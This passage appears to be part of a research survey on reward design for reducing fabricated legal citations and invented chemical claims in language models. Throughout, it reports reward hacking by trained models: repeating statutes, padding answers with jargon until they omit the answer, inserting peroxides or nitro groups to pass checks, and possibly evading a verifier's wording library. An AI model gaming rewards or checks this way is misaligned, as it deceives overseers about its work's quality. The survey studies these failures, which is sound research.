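LABPO did better on the legal task and kept most answers free of padding, but the comparison does not isolate the reason. LABPO returns to the best model found so far in training, and a developer could get part of that benefit from ordinary GRPO by choosing an earlier checkpoint. A simpler fix would be to count each distinct statute once, so that the six repetitions in the example would leave S5 at 0.5. A model could then pad its answers only with different real statutes that it could cite correctly. The experiment did not test this fix. It also did not include a version trained on the main reward alone, so the effect of S5 on fabrication remains uncertain.

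On the full benchmark, reinforcement learning added little beyond SFT. SFT raised the average score from 0.641 to 0.767, and LABPO with all six signals raised it to 0.779. GRPO reached 0.768 with the main reward alone and 0.767 with all the signals active throughout. In a side experiment, the scores of five runs that differed only in the order of the signals had a standard deviation of 0.003. Given that spread, LABPO's gain is probably real, while the differences between the other versions could be noise.

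### The missing experiment on invented cases

No published experiment appears to have trained a model with a reward based on checking its case citations against a database of court decisions. The evidence on legal citations concerns statutes and supplied texts far more than invented cases like Feldman's. Hu and colleagues trained a version on nearly 36,000 case-law examples, but they tested it on tasks answered with yes, no or a number, so the results don't show how often it invents cases.

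The closest experiment rewarded case citations without checking them. In the workshop paper *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Average citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. In 84 test answers, a program found 12 case names, eight of them distinct. "Boxx v. Long" appeared most often, at five times. Another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

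Nobody looked these names up, so the number of fabrications is unknown. The program kept only one word for each party, which makes some real cases look odd. "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real Supreme Court decision.

All 12 names passed a format test, but it required only that each party's name have at least three characters. For full citations, the test also limited the year, page and volume, with a maximum volume of 600. A rule like this cannot replace a lookup, because it would reject *Aves v. Shah*, the real decision in volume 997 that Liu and colleagues use as an example, and accept an invented case in volume 300.

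Sahoo and Shenk propose counting only citations that a case-law database can confirm, but they did not test this. Invented cases would then add nothing to the reward, but they would not reduce it either. An answer with two real cases and five invented ones would get the same citation reward as an answer with only the two real cases. A reward meant to reduce fabrication would also need a penalty for invented cases.

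#### Obstacles to a lookup reward

Such a penalty is hard to apply to cases that the program cannot find. In Naboulsi's study of open-weight models, 9.37% of 16,263 legal citations could not be verified, compared with 0.10% and 0.15% in the other two fields. The checks confirmed 59.3% of the legal citations as real, which leaves about 31% fabricated. If a reward treated the unverifiable citations as false, almost a quarter of its penalties would fall on citations that nobody had shown to be invented. Treating them as harmless, as Naboulsi did in his main count, could encourage models to produce citations that nobody can check.

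Models also recall few cases precisely. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on questions built from 1,000 real US court opinions. Without a search tool, even the strongest model scored below 7 out of 100 on supplying or completing the correct citation. Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced confident fabrication but did not make their citations more accurate.

This limits what a model could learn from a reward for the exact case. If a model gives the right case 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight answers contain no right one (0.95 to the power of 8), and the model would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO. A reward for any real case would give a more frequent signal, since a model can often name some real decision. But it would push the model towards famous cases, much as Goyal's reward pushed his model towards famous medical papers, and those cases may have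 little to do with the client's problem.

#### Why results on statutes may not apply to cases

The gap matters most in common-law systems, such as those of the United States and England, where earlier decisions are a source of law and courts must follow the rulings of higher courts. Liu and colleagues point out that a lawyer who invents a decision is in effect inventing law. Lawyers, clerks and judges still check case citations largely by hand, and checking a case that doesn't exist can take particularly long because it's unclear when to stop searching. Thailand and China rely mainly on written codes, so the training experiments cover the sources that matter most there.

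Cases are also harder to learn and check than statutes. The Chinese test questions in the HIPO study involve just over 800 provisions, many of which a model will have seen often in its initial training. US case law is far larger, and most decisions appear in few other texts. S5 can compare a quotation with the wording of a short provision, but a lawyer usually cites a case for a principle that the court developed over several pages, and often paraphrases it. A word-for-word comparison would catch false quotations from cases but not false summaries.

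A supplied-text check could avoid some of these problems. The model would search for decisions first and lose points for citing any that the search had not returned. The reward would not need a complete database, and an unpublished opinion would pass if the search found it. However, the length of court opinions would be an obstacle. The Thai researchers fitted ten statutory sections into a prompt of 8,192 tokens, and a single long opinion could fill that space. With fewer decisions in each prompt, the search results would more often omit the relevant one, and the model would then lose points for citing it even if it remembered the case correctly.

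## Learned judges and surface features as rewards for legal answers

No lookup can show whether a decision supports a lawyer's paraphrase of it, because that depends on the question, the facts and the court's reasoning. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on scoring Chinese legal answers, uses fixed rules to score features that don't depend on the question, such as sentence length and legal vocabulary. It uses a language model to score most of the criteria that do, including whether the answer relies on suitable statutes.

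Such a judge gives less certain verdicts than a lookup does. A lookup has gaps, but a person can confirm its verdict on any citation. A judging model may give different verdicts on two wordings of the same claim, and training then makes the higher-scoring wording more likely. Current models are also weak at this task. In Verma's test, GPT-5.4 with reasoning missed about 40% of the citations to the wrong page of a case. If nobody supplies the statute or case, the judge has to recognize an invented one from memory.

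### A small score for legal validity

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, added a judge's score to an ordinary reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on about 17,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, with reasoning mostly written by DeepSeek-R1, and then with GRPO on 8,000 questions. The GRPO reward was:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

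The accuracy reward is 1 if the model chooses the right options, and the format reward is 1 if it puts its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, judges legal validity and gives a score of 0, 1 or 2 depending on how well the reasoning agrees with the expected answer. Its criteria include whether the reasoning covers every option, applies a rule to the facts, and cites laws by their full names with accurate article numbers and content. The paper describes no database for the judge to consult, so a wrong article number lowers the score only if the judge detects the error on its own.

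A correct answer in the right format scores 1.0 with worthless reasoning and 1.2 with perfect reasoning, while a wrong answer scores at most 0.3. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so when every answer to a question is correct and properly formatted, the judge alone determines what the model learns from it. For example, if the judge gives four such answers 2, 1, 0 and 0, their rewards are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which become advantages of about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.

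Average accuracy on three Chinese legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 48.0% with SFT and to 53.2% with both stages. Cai, Zhao and colleagues show the effect of the legal validity score only as a curve. The model trained with this score improved faster and became more accurate than one trained on accuracy and format alone. They did not count fabricated citations, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's reasoning steps.

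### Checking the reasoning against a supplied passage

The legal half of *EvidenceRL* does not depend on the judge's memory. Tamo and colleagues used questions from the US bar exam, each with four options and a passage of law that bears on the answer. They computed the grounding score, g, as in their medical experiment. It runs from −1, when the passage contradicts the model's reasoning, to +1, when the passage supports it. With the weights they chose, the reward simplifies to:

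R = format + correctness + (g + 1)

Format and correctness are each scored 0 or 1. The paper's introduction mentions a language model that judges correctness, but training on the legal questions only compared the chosen option with the correct one.

A correct answer whose reasoning contradicts the passage (g = −0.9) scores 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. A wrong answer with well-supported reasoning (g = 0.9) scores 1 + 0 + 1.9 = 2.9. This scoring encourages the model to follow the passage instead of its memory, but a model could also score well by paraphrasing the passage and then guessing.

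For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that were both correct and supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a change well within the margin of error of about nine points. The preprint reports 173 test questions, but its percentages fit 117. If there were 117, "hallucinations" (wrong answers whose reasoning contradicts the passage) fell from 12 to 7. The researchers did not count citations.

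Tamo and colleagues rescored the five medical models' answers with a second NLI model to check whether training had only taught them to score well on the first. All the gains remained, but most were smaller. The share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 1.0 to 16.0 percentage points, compared with 5.3 to 29.8 under the original scorer. Hallucinations fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 to 13.4. The researchers suggest that the second model is less sensitive because it lacks biomedical training. That may be part of the reason, but overfitting to the original scorer would produce the same pattern.

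### Training a judge to recognize missing evidence

Both of these designs use only questions that have an answer. In practice, a search often fails to find the relevant law, and a good judge should then prefer an answer in which the model admits this. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer such answers in the preprint *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*.

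They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. For each question they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the supporting passage, and three left out that passage and everything else on the same topic. Four open-weight models answered each question using each of its sets, which produced 2,400 answers.

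Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each answer by whether it attempted the question and, if so, whether the passages supported it and whether it was correct and complete. A program compared the answers in pairs. If the supporting passage was present, an attempt beat an abstention, and the better-supported of two attempts won, with ties broken by correctness and then completeness. If the passage was missing, an abstention beat an attempt. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner.

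The researchers trained several models on these pairs with DPO. The reward for an answer is the probability that the trained model assigns to it, normally computed by summing the log probabilities of its tokens. This sum favours short answers. Refusals in the data had about 11 tokens and the competing answers about 100. A refusal averaging −1 per token would score about −11, while a competing answer averaging −0.5 would score about −50, even though its tokens are more probable on average. The models could therefore learn about length instead of evidence.

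To remove this shortcut, Franzone and colleagues had a model rewrite the short responses as longer ones, and in the legal test they averaged over tokens instead of summing. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model ranked 59.3% of the legal test pairs correctly. Training on the original legal pairs and a set of general pairs raised this to 66.0%, and using the rewritten legal pairs raised it to 84.9%.

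The last figure probably overstates the improvement because the researchers rewrote the test pairs with the same method. For instance, when the supporting passage was present, they replaced the brief refusal with a confident answer and told the rewriting model to ignore the passages and not cite them. The reward model may have learned to recognize that style.

To check the labels, the researchers had three other language models label all 2,400 answers, but they did not measure agreement with legal experts. Pairs rebuilt from the independent labels kept the same winner in 91.7% of cases and reversed it in 1.2%. The models agreed less on whether the passages supported an answer, the label closest to detecting an unsupportive citation. They gave the same label 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% expected by chance.

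Franzone and colleagues did not use the reward models to train a model that writes legal answers, so any effect on fabrication is unknown.

### Rewarding the look of a legal answer

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately used a reward that ignores both evidence and correctness:

R = 1.0 × C + 0.7 × J + 0.3 × L

C, J and L are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in the answer. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three in either direction.

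Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. The model was prompted to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.072.

The trained model got fewer questions right mainly because the share of its responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. For one contract question, the untrained model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause and never answered. Among the roughly 35 test questions the trained model answered, it got 65.7% right, compared with 55.6% before training. That sample is too small to show that its legal ability survived, and on a smaller test it got only one of five right.

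The likely cause is a limit of 256 tokens per response. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, and many probably ended before the model reached the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or just reached the token limit. They also give a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. The proof mainly shows that leaving out the answer does not lower the reward, since a response of the same length that ended with an answer would earn just as much.

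Length had the smallest weight in the reward. Judging from the published averages, the increase from 107 to 193 words added only about 0.4 points, so most of the rise in reward came from citations and legal terms. But the extra length probably caused most of the damage.

#### Three diagnostics

Sahoo and Shenk propose three measures for detecting such failures, and report problems with each.

The Confidence Theater Score measures how lawyerly a response looks by combining its citations, legal terms and length into a number between 0 and 1. As scaled, it depends almost entirely on length. A correct two-word answer scored 0.445, while a 203-word response that gave no answer scored 0.988. Training rewards the same features, so afterwards nearly every response scores close to 1 and the score cannot separate good responses from bad ones.

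The Regret Gap subtracts the improvement in correctness from the rise in reward:

gap = rise in reward − α × rise in correctness

The constant α converts correctness into reward points. The researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming reward and correctness still move together then. The gap ended at about 1.1, which is consistent with the failure. But on a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 of 476, so the assumption probably did not hold. The measure also requires known correct answers, and a developer who has those can track accuracy directly.

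The Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of citations in a response that pass a format test, and a response with no recognizable citation scores 0. After training, the rate averaged only 0.107, although all 12 case names that the program extracted passed. The low average mainly shows that most responses had no recognizable citation, and it doesn't measure how often citations were fabricated.

#### Why a format check cannot detect invention

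A format check examines only the text of a citation, which can look normal even if the case does not exist. The rule here allows volumes up to 600 and pages up to 9,999, which gives about six million combinations for a single series of reports. Most of these do not correspond to the first page of any case.

Stricter limits would catch a few more errors, such as a citation to a volume not yet published. They would still accept an invented case with a plausible number, which language models produce easily.

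Adding the format check to the reward would not have helped either, because if every citation passes, counting only those that pass is the same as counting all of them. The model could also repeat one name to earn more reward, much as Qwen3-8B repeated real statutes to raise its ratio reward in the Chinese experiment.

#### What a bad reward shows about better ones

The collapse is good evidence against rewarding surface features alone, but weak evidence against rewards that include correctness. Under the *Unilaw-R1* reward, a model that omitted its answer would lose 0.9 points for accuracy and could not recover them with legal language. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that their reward would need a bonus of more than two points before a bare correct answer could compete with a long response without a correct answer. They tested only one model, one set of weights and one seed. Placing the answer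 first or allowing longer responses might have prevented much of the collapse.

Some rewards meant for practical use include surface features, and Naboulsi's small preference model shows how such features can favour answers with more citations. The style score in *LexReward* compares an answer with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on its mix of legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases. Unlike the reward in *Better Call Reward*, it favours typical legal writing rather than as much jargon as possible. Cai, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on these style scores and used it in GRPO, which raised a separate style rating from 7.32 to 8.54 out of 10. They report only that rating for the style-trained model, so the results don't show whether it became less accurate.

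### How well reward models judge citations

Neither of the two recent legal benchmarks for reward models measures citation accuracy directly. In LegalRewardBench, which Franzone and colleagues built from their preference pairs, 138 of the 156 test pairs concern whether to answer or abstain. Only 12 depend on whether the passages support the answer. An answer that names the wrong Act could fall into this group, but the benchmark does not score such errors separately.

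The same researchers tested existing reward models on general questions with supplied texts. Skywork-Reward-8B ranked 46.3% of the answer pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. When the texts did not contain the answer, it scored the abstention above an unsupported answer in only 2% of pairs, so training with such a reward model could encourage fabrication.

*LexReward* comes closer to measuring citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores an answer's content from 0 to 1 on each of four parts, the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision, and the content reward is the average. The judge's instructions include considering fabricated content, but its input contains only the question and the answer. Even if it gives the statutes a 0 because all of them are invented, an otherwise perfect answer still scores 0.75.

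Cai, Dai and colleagues tested how well this judge selects the best of five answers written by different models. On a task that asks for the relevant statutory articles, the five models' average F1 score was 53.4. The judge's selections scored 79.0, or 79.5 when it considered only the statutes. The team also trained a reward model, LexRM, on preferences derived from the judge's scores, and LexRM's selections scored 77.7. These results suggest that a judge can recognize better statute citations without a database. However, one of the five models may have been much better than the others, and the judge could then have scored well just by recognizing that model's answers. As in the Thai experiment, F1 does not distinguish invented articles from real but irrelevant ones.

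As a training reward, LexRM improved statute scores less than a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 75.5 on the same task after SFT, and GRPO raised this to 78.6 with LexRM and 80.5 with the rule. LexRM gave a higher average across five legal tasks, 66.7 against 60.9 for the rule. On a separate test of reasoning in tort cases, SFT lowered the statute score from 42.1 to 39.4, and GRPO with a version of LexRM trained to judge reasoning left it almost unchanged at 39.6.

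## Rewards against invented molecules and false chemical claims

A program can check many chemical claims without a judging model. The SMILES string CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O stands for aspirin and specifies how its atoms are connected. A program can use the string alone to count the oxygen atoms, find the carboxylic acid and detect any atom with too many bonds. Checking whether anyone knows the compound or could make it is harder and requires data from outside the string.

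### Four tests for a compound

Developers can choose among four tests, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

| Test | What the program checks | What it can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| The string parses | The notation is correct and no atom has too many bonds | Molecules too unstable to keep |
| The structure is plausible | Its parts all occur in known molecules | Compounds that nobody has reported |
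| A registry lists it | A database such as PubChem contains the name or structure | Compounds that somebody recorded but never made |
| Someone can buy or make it | A supplier sells it, or a predicted reaction produces it | Reactions that fail in the laboratory |

For the first test, most researchers use RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit. It rejects a string with an unclosed bracket, and it rejects CC(C)(C)(C)C, the earlier example with a five-bonded carbon. But it accepts COOOOOOC, a chain of six oxygen atoms with a carbon at each end, because every atom has the right number of bonds. A chain of oxygen that long would fall apart. The second test is meant to catch such structures.

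PubChem, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health, is a common choice for the third test. A PubChem entry doesn't prove that anyone has made the compound. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) required further evidence, such as an official hazard classification, when they wanted only molecules that chemists had made. The third and fourth tests can also give different results, because a new compound may be missing from every registry and still be easy to make from commercially available ingredients.

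A compound's absence from a registry means different things depending on the request. If a patient asks how to treat high blood pressure and the model recommends a drug by name, the answer implies that a company makes the drug and doctors prescribe it, so a registry should list it. If a search that allows for brand names and spelling variants finds nothing, the model has almost certainly made a mistake.

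A chemist who asks for a new molecule that might block a certain enzyme wants one that is not already in a registry. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (Ouyang, Lan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes designing molecules from searching existing databases, and cites an estimate of up to 10^33 possible molecules. A registry with a billion entries would contain one in 10^24 of them. Rewarding a design model for producing molecules in the registry would therefore train it to copy known compounds, so the second and fourth tests are more useful for this task.

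### Paying for valid structures

Zuo, Fan and Nie (2025), in *BioMedGPT-Mol*, a preprint, built the first test into a reward for planning chemical syntheses. Their model, based on Qwen3-8B, receives a target molecule and works backwards to starting materials that a chemist can buy, listing the compounds in between. After SFT, they trained it with GRPO and this reward:

1. The answer gets 0.5 points if it has the required format.
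2. If the format is right, it gets another 0.5 points when RDKit accepts every molecule in it.
3. If every molecule is valid, it gets 1 more point when the starting materials exactly match those of a known route.

A correct plan scores 2, and a wrong plan made of valid molecules scores 1. A plan with the right starting materials but one invalid intermediate scores 0.5, less than the wrong plan. For intermediates, the reward checks only validity, so a plan with COOOOOOC as an intermediate could still score 2.

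The validity points probably had little effect. Before the reward-based stage, 98.9% to 99.9% of the molecules the model wrote in three other generation tasks were valid, so the points would rarely have distinguished one rollout from another. Zuo and colleagues do not compare validity before and after that stage. Their finished planner found the right starting materials for 43.6% of the test molecules, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method.

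Validity is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In one of the three generation tasks, the model had to write the molecule that a text described. It wrote a valid molecule 98.9% of the time and the correct one 29.6% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the first test by using a different notation, SELFIES. Every SELFIES string decodes to a molecule that obeys the bonding rules, though the molecule can still be absurd. They instead reward calculated properties, such as how closely a molecule resembles existing drugs.

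### Plausible molecules and ingredients on sale

Narayanan and colleagues at the research organization FutureHouse trained ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 problems, mostly with GRPO. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a peer-reviewed conference. In a typical problem, the model must propose a molecule with a given formula or change a molecule so that it dissolves better in water. The reward is usually 1 if the answer has the right format and meets every condition, and 0 otherwise.

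Early versions of the reward had a weak plausibility check, and the model exploited it. When a question required a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms are bonded to each other. This worked because inserting an oxygen atom into an existing bond adds one oxygen to the formula without changing the rest of it. To make molecules more soluble, the model added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogen atoms. Narayanan and colleagues tried handwritten rules, trained models and a drug-likeness score as checks, and found all of them open to such exploits.

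They replaced these with a comparison against known chemistry:

1. A program takes a large set of molecules that chemists have made and cuts out all their rings.
2. For every atom in those molecules, it records the atom together with everything up to two bonds away.
3. It cuts up each molecule that the model proposes in the same way.
4. The proposal passes only if every ring and every fragment already occurs in the known set.

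COOOOOOC would fail this check unless the set contained a similar chain of oxygen atoms. The check also rejects any molecule with a new type of ring, even if a chemist could make it, which is why Narayanan and colleagues call the check relatively conservative. But it can also accept familiar fragments in a combination that nobody could make, because it examines only small pieces.

Narayanan and colleagues consider the check essential. It rejected many answers in training, especially when the model had to complete a partial SMILES string or match a formula. They also apply it in the final test, so ether0's accuracy on these tasks counts only molecules that pass.

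The model then exploited the reward in a subtler way, by adding nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) far more often than a drug designer would want. Nitro groups are common in real chemistry, so every fragment passed. The researchers listed unwelcome features, including nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and long carbon chains. For the last 50 of the 434 steps in the final training stage, a correct answer with none of these features earned an extra point. A correct answer with a nitro group still scored higher than a wrong answer, but lower than a correct answer with none of the listed features.

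They had also tried to remove such answers from the examples for an intermediate round of SFT, but kept them for SMILES completion because too few correct answers would have remained. That suggests how heavily the model had come to depend on these features on that task.

#### Checking the starting materials

One ether0 task comes close to a registry lookup. The model must propose a single reaction that produces a target molecule. Its answer is rewarded only if every ingredient appears in a large catalogue of commercially available compounds and a separate model, the Molecular Transformer, predicts that the ingredients react to form the target.

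The catalogue check works much like a citation lookup. An invented ingredient is not in the catalogue of ingredients on sale, so an answer that includes one gets no reward. The program compares structures instead of names, which avoids problems with abbreviations and near matches. To save memory, it stores the catalogue in a Bloom filter, an index that never misses an entry but occasionally indicates a match for one that isn't there, so a few invented ingredients could pass.

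The prediction is less reliable. On the researchers' own test of reaction outcomes, the published Molecular Transformer was right 64.1% of the time, while ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. The reward for planning a reaction therefore depends on a model that predicts reactions less accurately than ether0. The Molecular Transformer's error rate may be lower on the planning task, because the researchers generated the targets from well-established types of reaction. Still, ether0 could learn to propose reactions that the Molecular Transformer wrongly predicts will work.

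### Checking the reasoning against the molecule

All of these rewards score the final structure, but the reasoning before it can be false even when the structure is right. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) gives an example from Chem-R, an 8-billion-parameter chemistry model. Chem-R had to write the molecule that matched a description. Its answer was exactly right, but its reasoning mentioned nitrogen atoms, which the molecule does not contain.

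Li and colleagues check claims about functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms that give a molecule its typical behaviour. Aspirin, for instance, has an ester and a carboxylic acid. Their verifier uses fixed rules:

1. It searches the reasoning for the names of functional groups and ring systems, including synonyms.
2. For each one, RDKit looks for the corresponding arrangement of atoms in the molecules that matter for the task.
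3. If the question doesn't mention the group, and neither the model's final molecule nor the reference answer contains it, the claim counts as fabricated.

The details vary with the task. When the model describes a given molecule, for example, the verifier compares its claims with that molecule alone.

Li and colleagues then measured the fabrication rate at four stages in the training of one model. The rate is the share of named groups that were fabricated, with each group counted once per response. The model gave 16,107 responses at each stage, across twelve tasks:

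| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After SFT on chemistry | 22.1% |
| After GRPO with a reward for the answer alone (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After more GRPO with a reward that checks the reasoning (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

The last stage did not measurably reduce task performance. The model's reasoning also stayed about as long as before, so the model did not simply stop making claims.

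SFT lowered fabrication here but coincided with the largest increase in fabrication in Naboulsi's study of citations. The two results are compatible because Naboulsi's models learned to cite far more often, while the fabrication rate here is a share of the claims made. Rewarding answers alone left fabrication almost unchanged here but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims in *MedAgent-R1*.

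#### Why a reward for the answer leaves false claims in place

Suppose two rollouts end with the correct structure of aspirin. The first includes the correct claim that the molecule has an ester and a carboxylic acid. The second also includes the false claim that it has an amide. A reward based only on the final answer gives both the same score, so training that reinforces the first also reinforces the second, including its false claim about the amide.

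Li and colleagues make the more general point that if the reward depends only on the question and the answer, two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities have the same expected reward, however much their reasoning differs. Training with this reward therefore cannot favour the one whose reasoning is truthful.

A reward for correct answers could still discourage false claims indirectly if those claims led the model to wrong answers, but in Chem-R they hardly do. On 3,300 questions that asked for a molecule matching a description, 41% of Chem-R's answers were exactly right, and about 31% of those correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim. The average fabrication score was nearly the same for correct answers (6.4) as for wrong ones (6.8).

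An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They took 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly and replaced the functional groups named in its reasoning with wrong ones. When the model continued from the altered reasoning, 5.1% of its answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they altered the groups in the question instead. The model evidently works mostly from the question, so a false statement in its reasoning rarely changes its answer, and a reward for correct answers does little to discourage such statements.

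#### How the checked reward works

The new reward combines four parts:

R = 0.1 × F + 0.4 × gate × A + 0.4 × (1 − H/100) + 0.2 × G

F is the format score and A is the score for the answer. The gate is 1 if the reasoning contains no fabricated claim and 0 otherwise, so a single false claim cancels the credit for a correct answer. H is a general error score from 0 to 100 that covers both the reasoning and the final molecule. G rewards the model for naming groups that are really there:

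G = 2 × min(v, 5)/5 × v/(v + f)

Here v is the number of verified groups and f is the number of fabricated ones. For the two aspirin rollouts, if they contain no other errors, the rewards are:

| | Two true claims | Two true claims and one false |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answer | 0.40 | 0 |
| General error score | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Verified groups | 0.16 | 0.107 |
| Total | 1.06 | 0.58 |

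A third true claim would have added 0.08 to the reward, while the false one subtracted 0.48. When the answer is correct, naming one more group raises the expected reward only if the model assigns at least an 86% probability to that group being present (0.48 / 0.56).

The last part of the reward prevents an exploit that Ji and colleagues saw in medicine, where the model shortened its answers to avoid contradiction. A response that names no groups earns up to 0.4 points less. The verifier also counts each type of group only once, so repeating a true claim earns nothing more, unlike in the Chinese experiment with statutes.

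Li and colleagues trained Chem-R for 936 more steps on 80,000 examples, none of which overlapped with the test. The share of responses without fabricated claims rose to between 84% and 91%, depending on the task. The average fabrication score fell by 73% when the model wrote molecules from descriptions and by 95% when it proposed ingredients for a reaction.

#### How far the result can be trusted

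The same verifier supplied the reward and measured the outcome, so any false claim it can't detect is missing from both. It recognizes only the wordings in its library. One of the researchers, who did not know which model had written each response, reviewed 257 of the extracted claims and confirmed that the verifier had read 249 (96.9%) correctly. This audit did not cover claims the verifier had missed, so the verifier's recall is unknown. Chem-R-Faithful may have learned to express doubtful claims in words outside the library. The reward for verified groups encourages the model to state true claims in wording the verifier recognizes, but gives it no reason to do so for false ones.

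The audit also makes the 4.3% figure harder to interpret. If the verifier misreads about 3% of claims, some of the remaining fabrications may be verifier errors.

A second concern is that the model may have learned a shortcut. The verifier accepts a group if it occurs in the model's final molecule, so a model can choose a structure first and then describe it, and its claims will pass even if the structure is wrong. The share of responses that contained the complete final structure within the reasoning rose from 14% to 22%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may have caused this rise, and that the model may not be reasoning more faithfully step by step.

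Their other tests support that doubt. Among correct answers whose reasoning included a draft in SMILES, replacing the named functional groups with wrong ones made 5.7% of Chem-R's answers wrong, but only 1.8% of Chem-R-Faithful's. Replacing the draft with a wrong structure made 11.4% of Chem-R's answers wrong and 31.9% of Chem-R-Faithful's. After training, the statements about functional groups were more often true, but they had even less effect on the answer.

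The experiment also lacks a control in which Chem-R trained for another 936 steps on the same data with a reward for the answer alone. Earlier training with such a reward had not reduced fabrication, so the check very probably caused most of the improvement, though not necessarily all of it. Li and colleagues trained one model once and describe the result as a proof of concept.

The 4.3% is a rate of false claims about molecules, not of invented compounds. A response can name only groups that its molecule has and still propose a molecule that nobody knows or could make.

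### Invented names

None of the rewards described so far involved looking up a compound's name. With ether0, invented names became more common as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Narayanan and colleagues noticed them in the model's reasoning as training went on, along with words in Arabic script and nonsensical formatting. The reward depended only on the final structure, so none of this lowered the score.

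To clean up the reasoning, they had GPT-4.1 grade it and removed the worst examples from the data for the intermediate round of SFT. This improved the reasoning slightly and raised test accuracy by a few percentage points. But they told GPT-4.1 to look for typing errors, foreign characters and irrelevant text, and not to assess scientific claims, so a well-spelled invented name could easily pass. The grades also combined made-up names with the other faults in one category, so they do not show how common the names were.

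A model can also invent a name for a real compound. In one problem, ether0 had to identify azaleatin, a plant substance, from its formula and some background. Azaleatin is quercetin, a common plant pigment, with one extra methyl group. The model did not seem to know the name, so it called the substance "Quercetin-C" in its reasoning, but it wrote the correct structure. Looking up the name would have flagged an invention, even though the structure would have matched azaleatin. The structure matters more to a chemist, but a patient who reads about a drug has only the name.

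A compound's name strongly influences what models write about it. In *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions about molecules, giving both the drug's name and its SMILES string. Accuracy fell by 21% when they hid the name or added a misleading one, but by only about 5% when they removed the SMILES string. The models had mostly learned to connect properties with names rather than structures. Given an invented name, such a model would probably describe whatever drug the name resembles.

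To counter this, Li, Lv and colleagues first fine-tuned models on questions in which "this molecule" replaced the molecule's name. They then used DPO on 2,000 questions, pairing each correct answer with worse ones. They made some of the worse answers by swapping terms from a database of 97,219 chemical entities into correct answers, and sampled others from the model itself, four per question. They report that the method reduces hallucination. But the swapped-in terms come from descriptions of real compounds, so these pairs teach a model to avoid wrong terms, not nonexistent ones. The method also treats every sampled answer as worse, even if it is correct.

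#### Wrong formulas for real drugs

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measured a related error in current models. They asked models for facts about real compounds and compared the molecular formulas in the answers with PubChem. Among answers with a formula their program could read, the formula was wrong for none of the well-known compounds and for 58% of the most recent ones, such as the cancer drug sotorasib. The study did not measure how often models invent drugs, since it asked only about real compounds.

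They used the database to correct answers, not to train the models. When a formula didn't match, the program gave the model the right one and asked it to answer again. Errors fell from 22% to 4% on average, with large differences between models:

| Model | Wrong formulas before | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

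The improvement is statistically significant only for the last two. Another 22% of answers contained no formula the program could recognize. If these count as failures too, 25% of answers still failed after correction. Asking the models to criticize their own answers without a database changed the formula error rate by at most one percentage point.

For rare compounds, this kind of correction is probably more effective than a training reward. Polat and colleagues also tried generating eight answers and keeping the best. This worked well for the energy released or absorbed when a material forms, because the right value was often among the eight. For formulas that a model had never learned, none of the eight answers was right. A training reward would have the same problem and could at most teach the model to leave the formula out.

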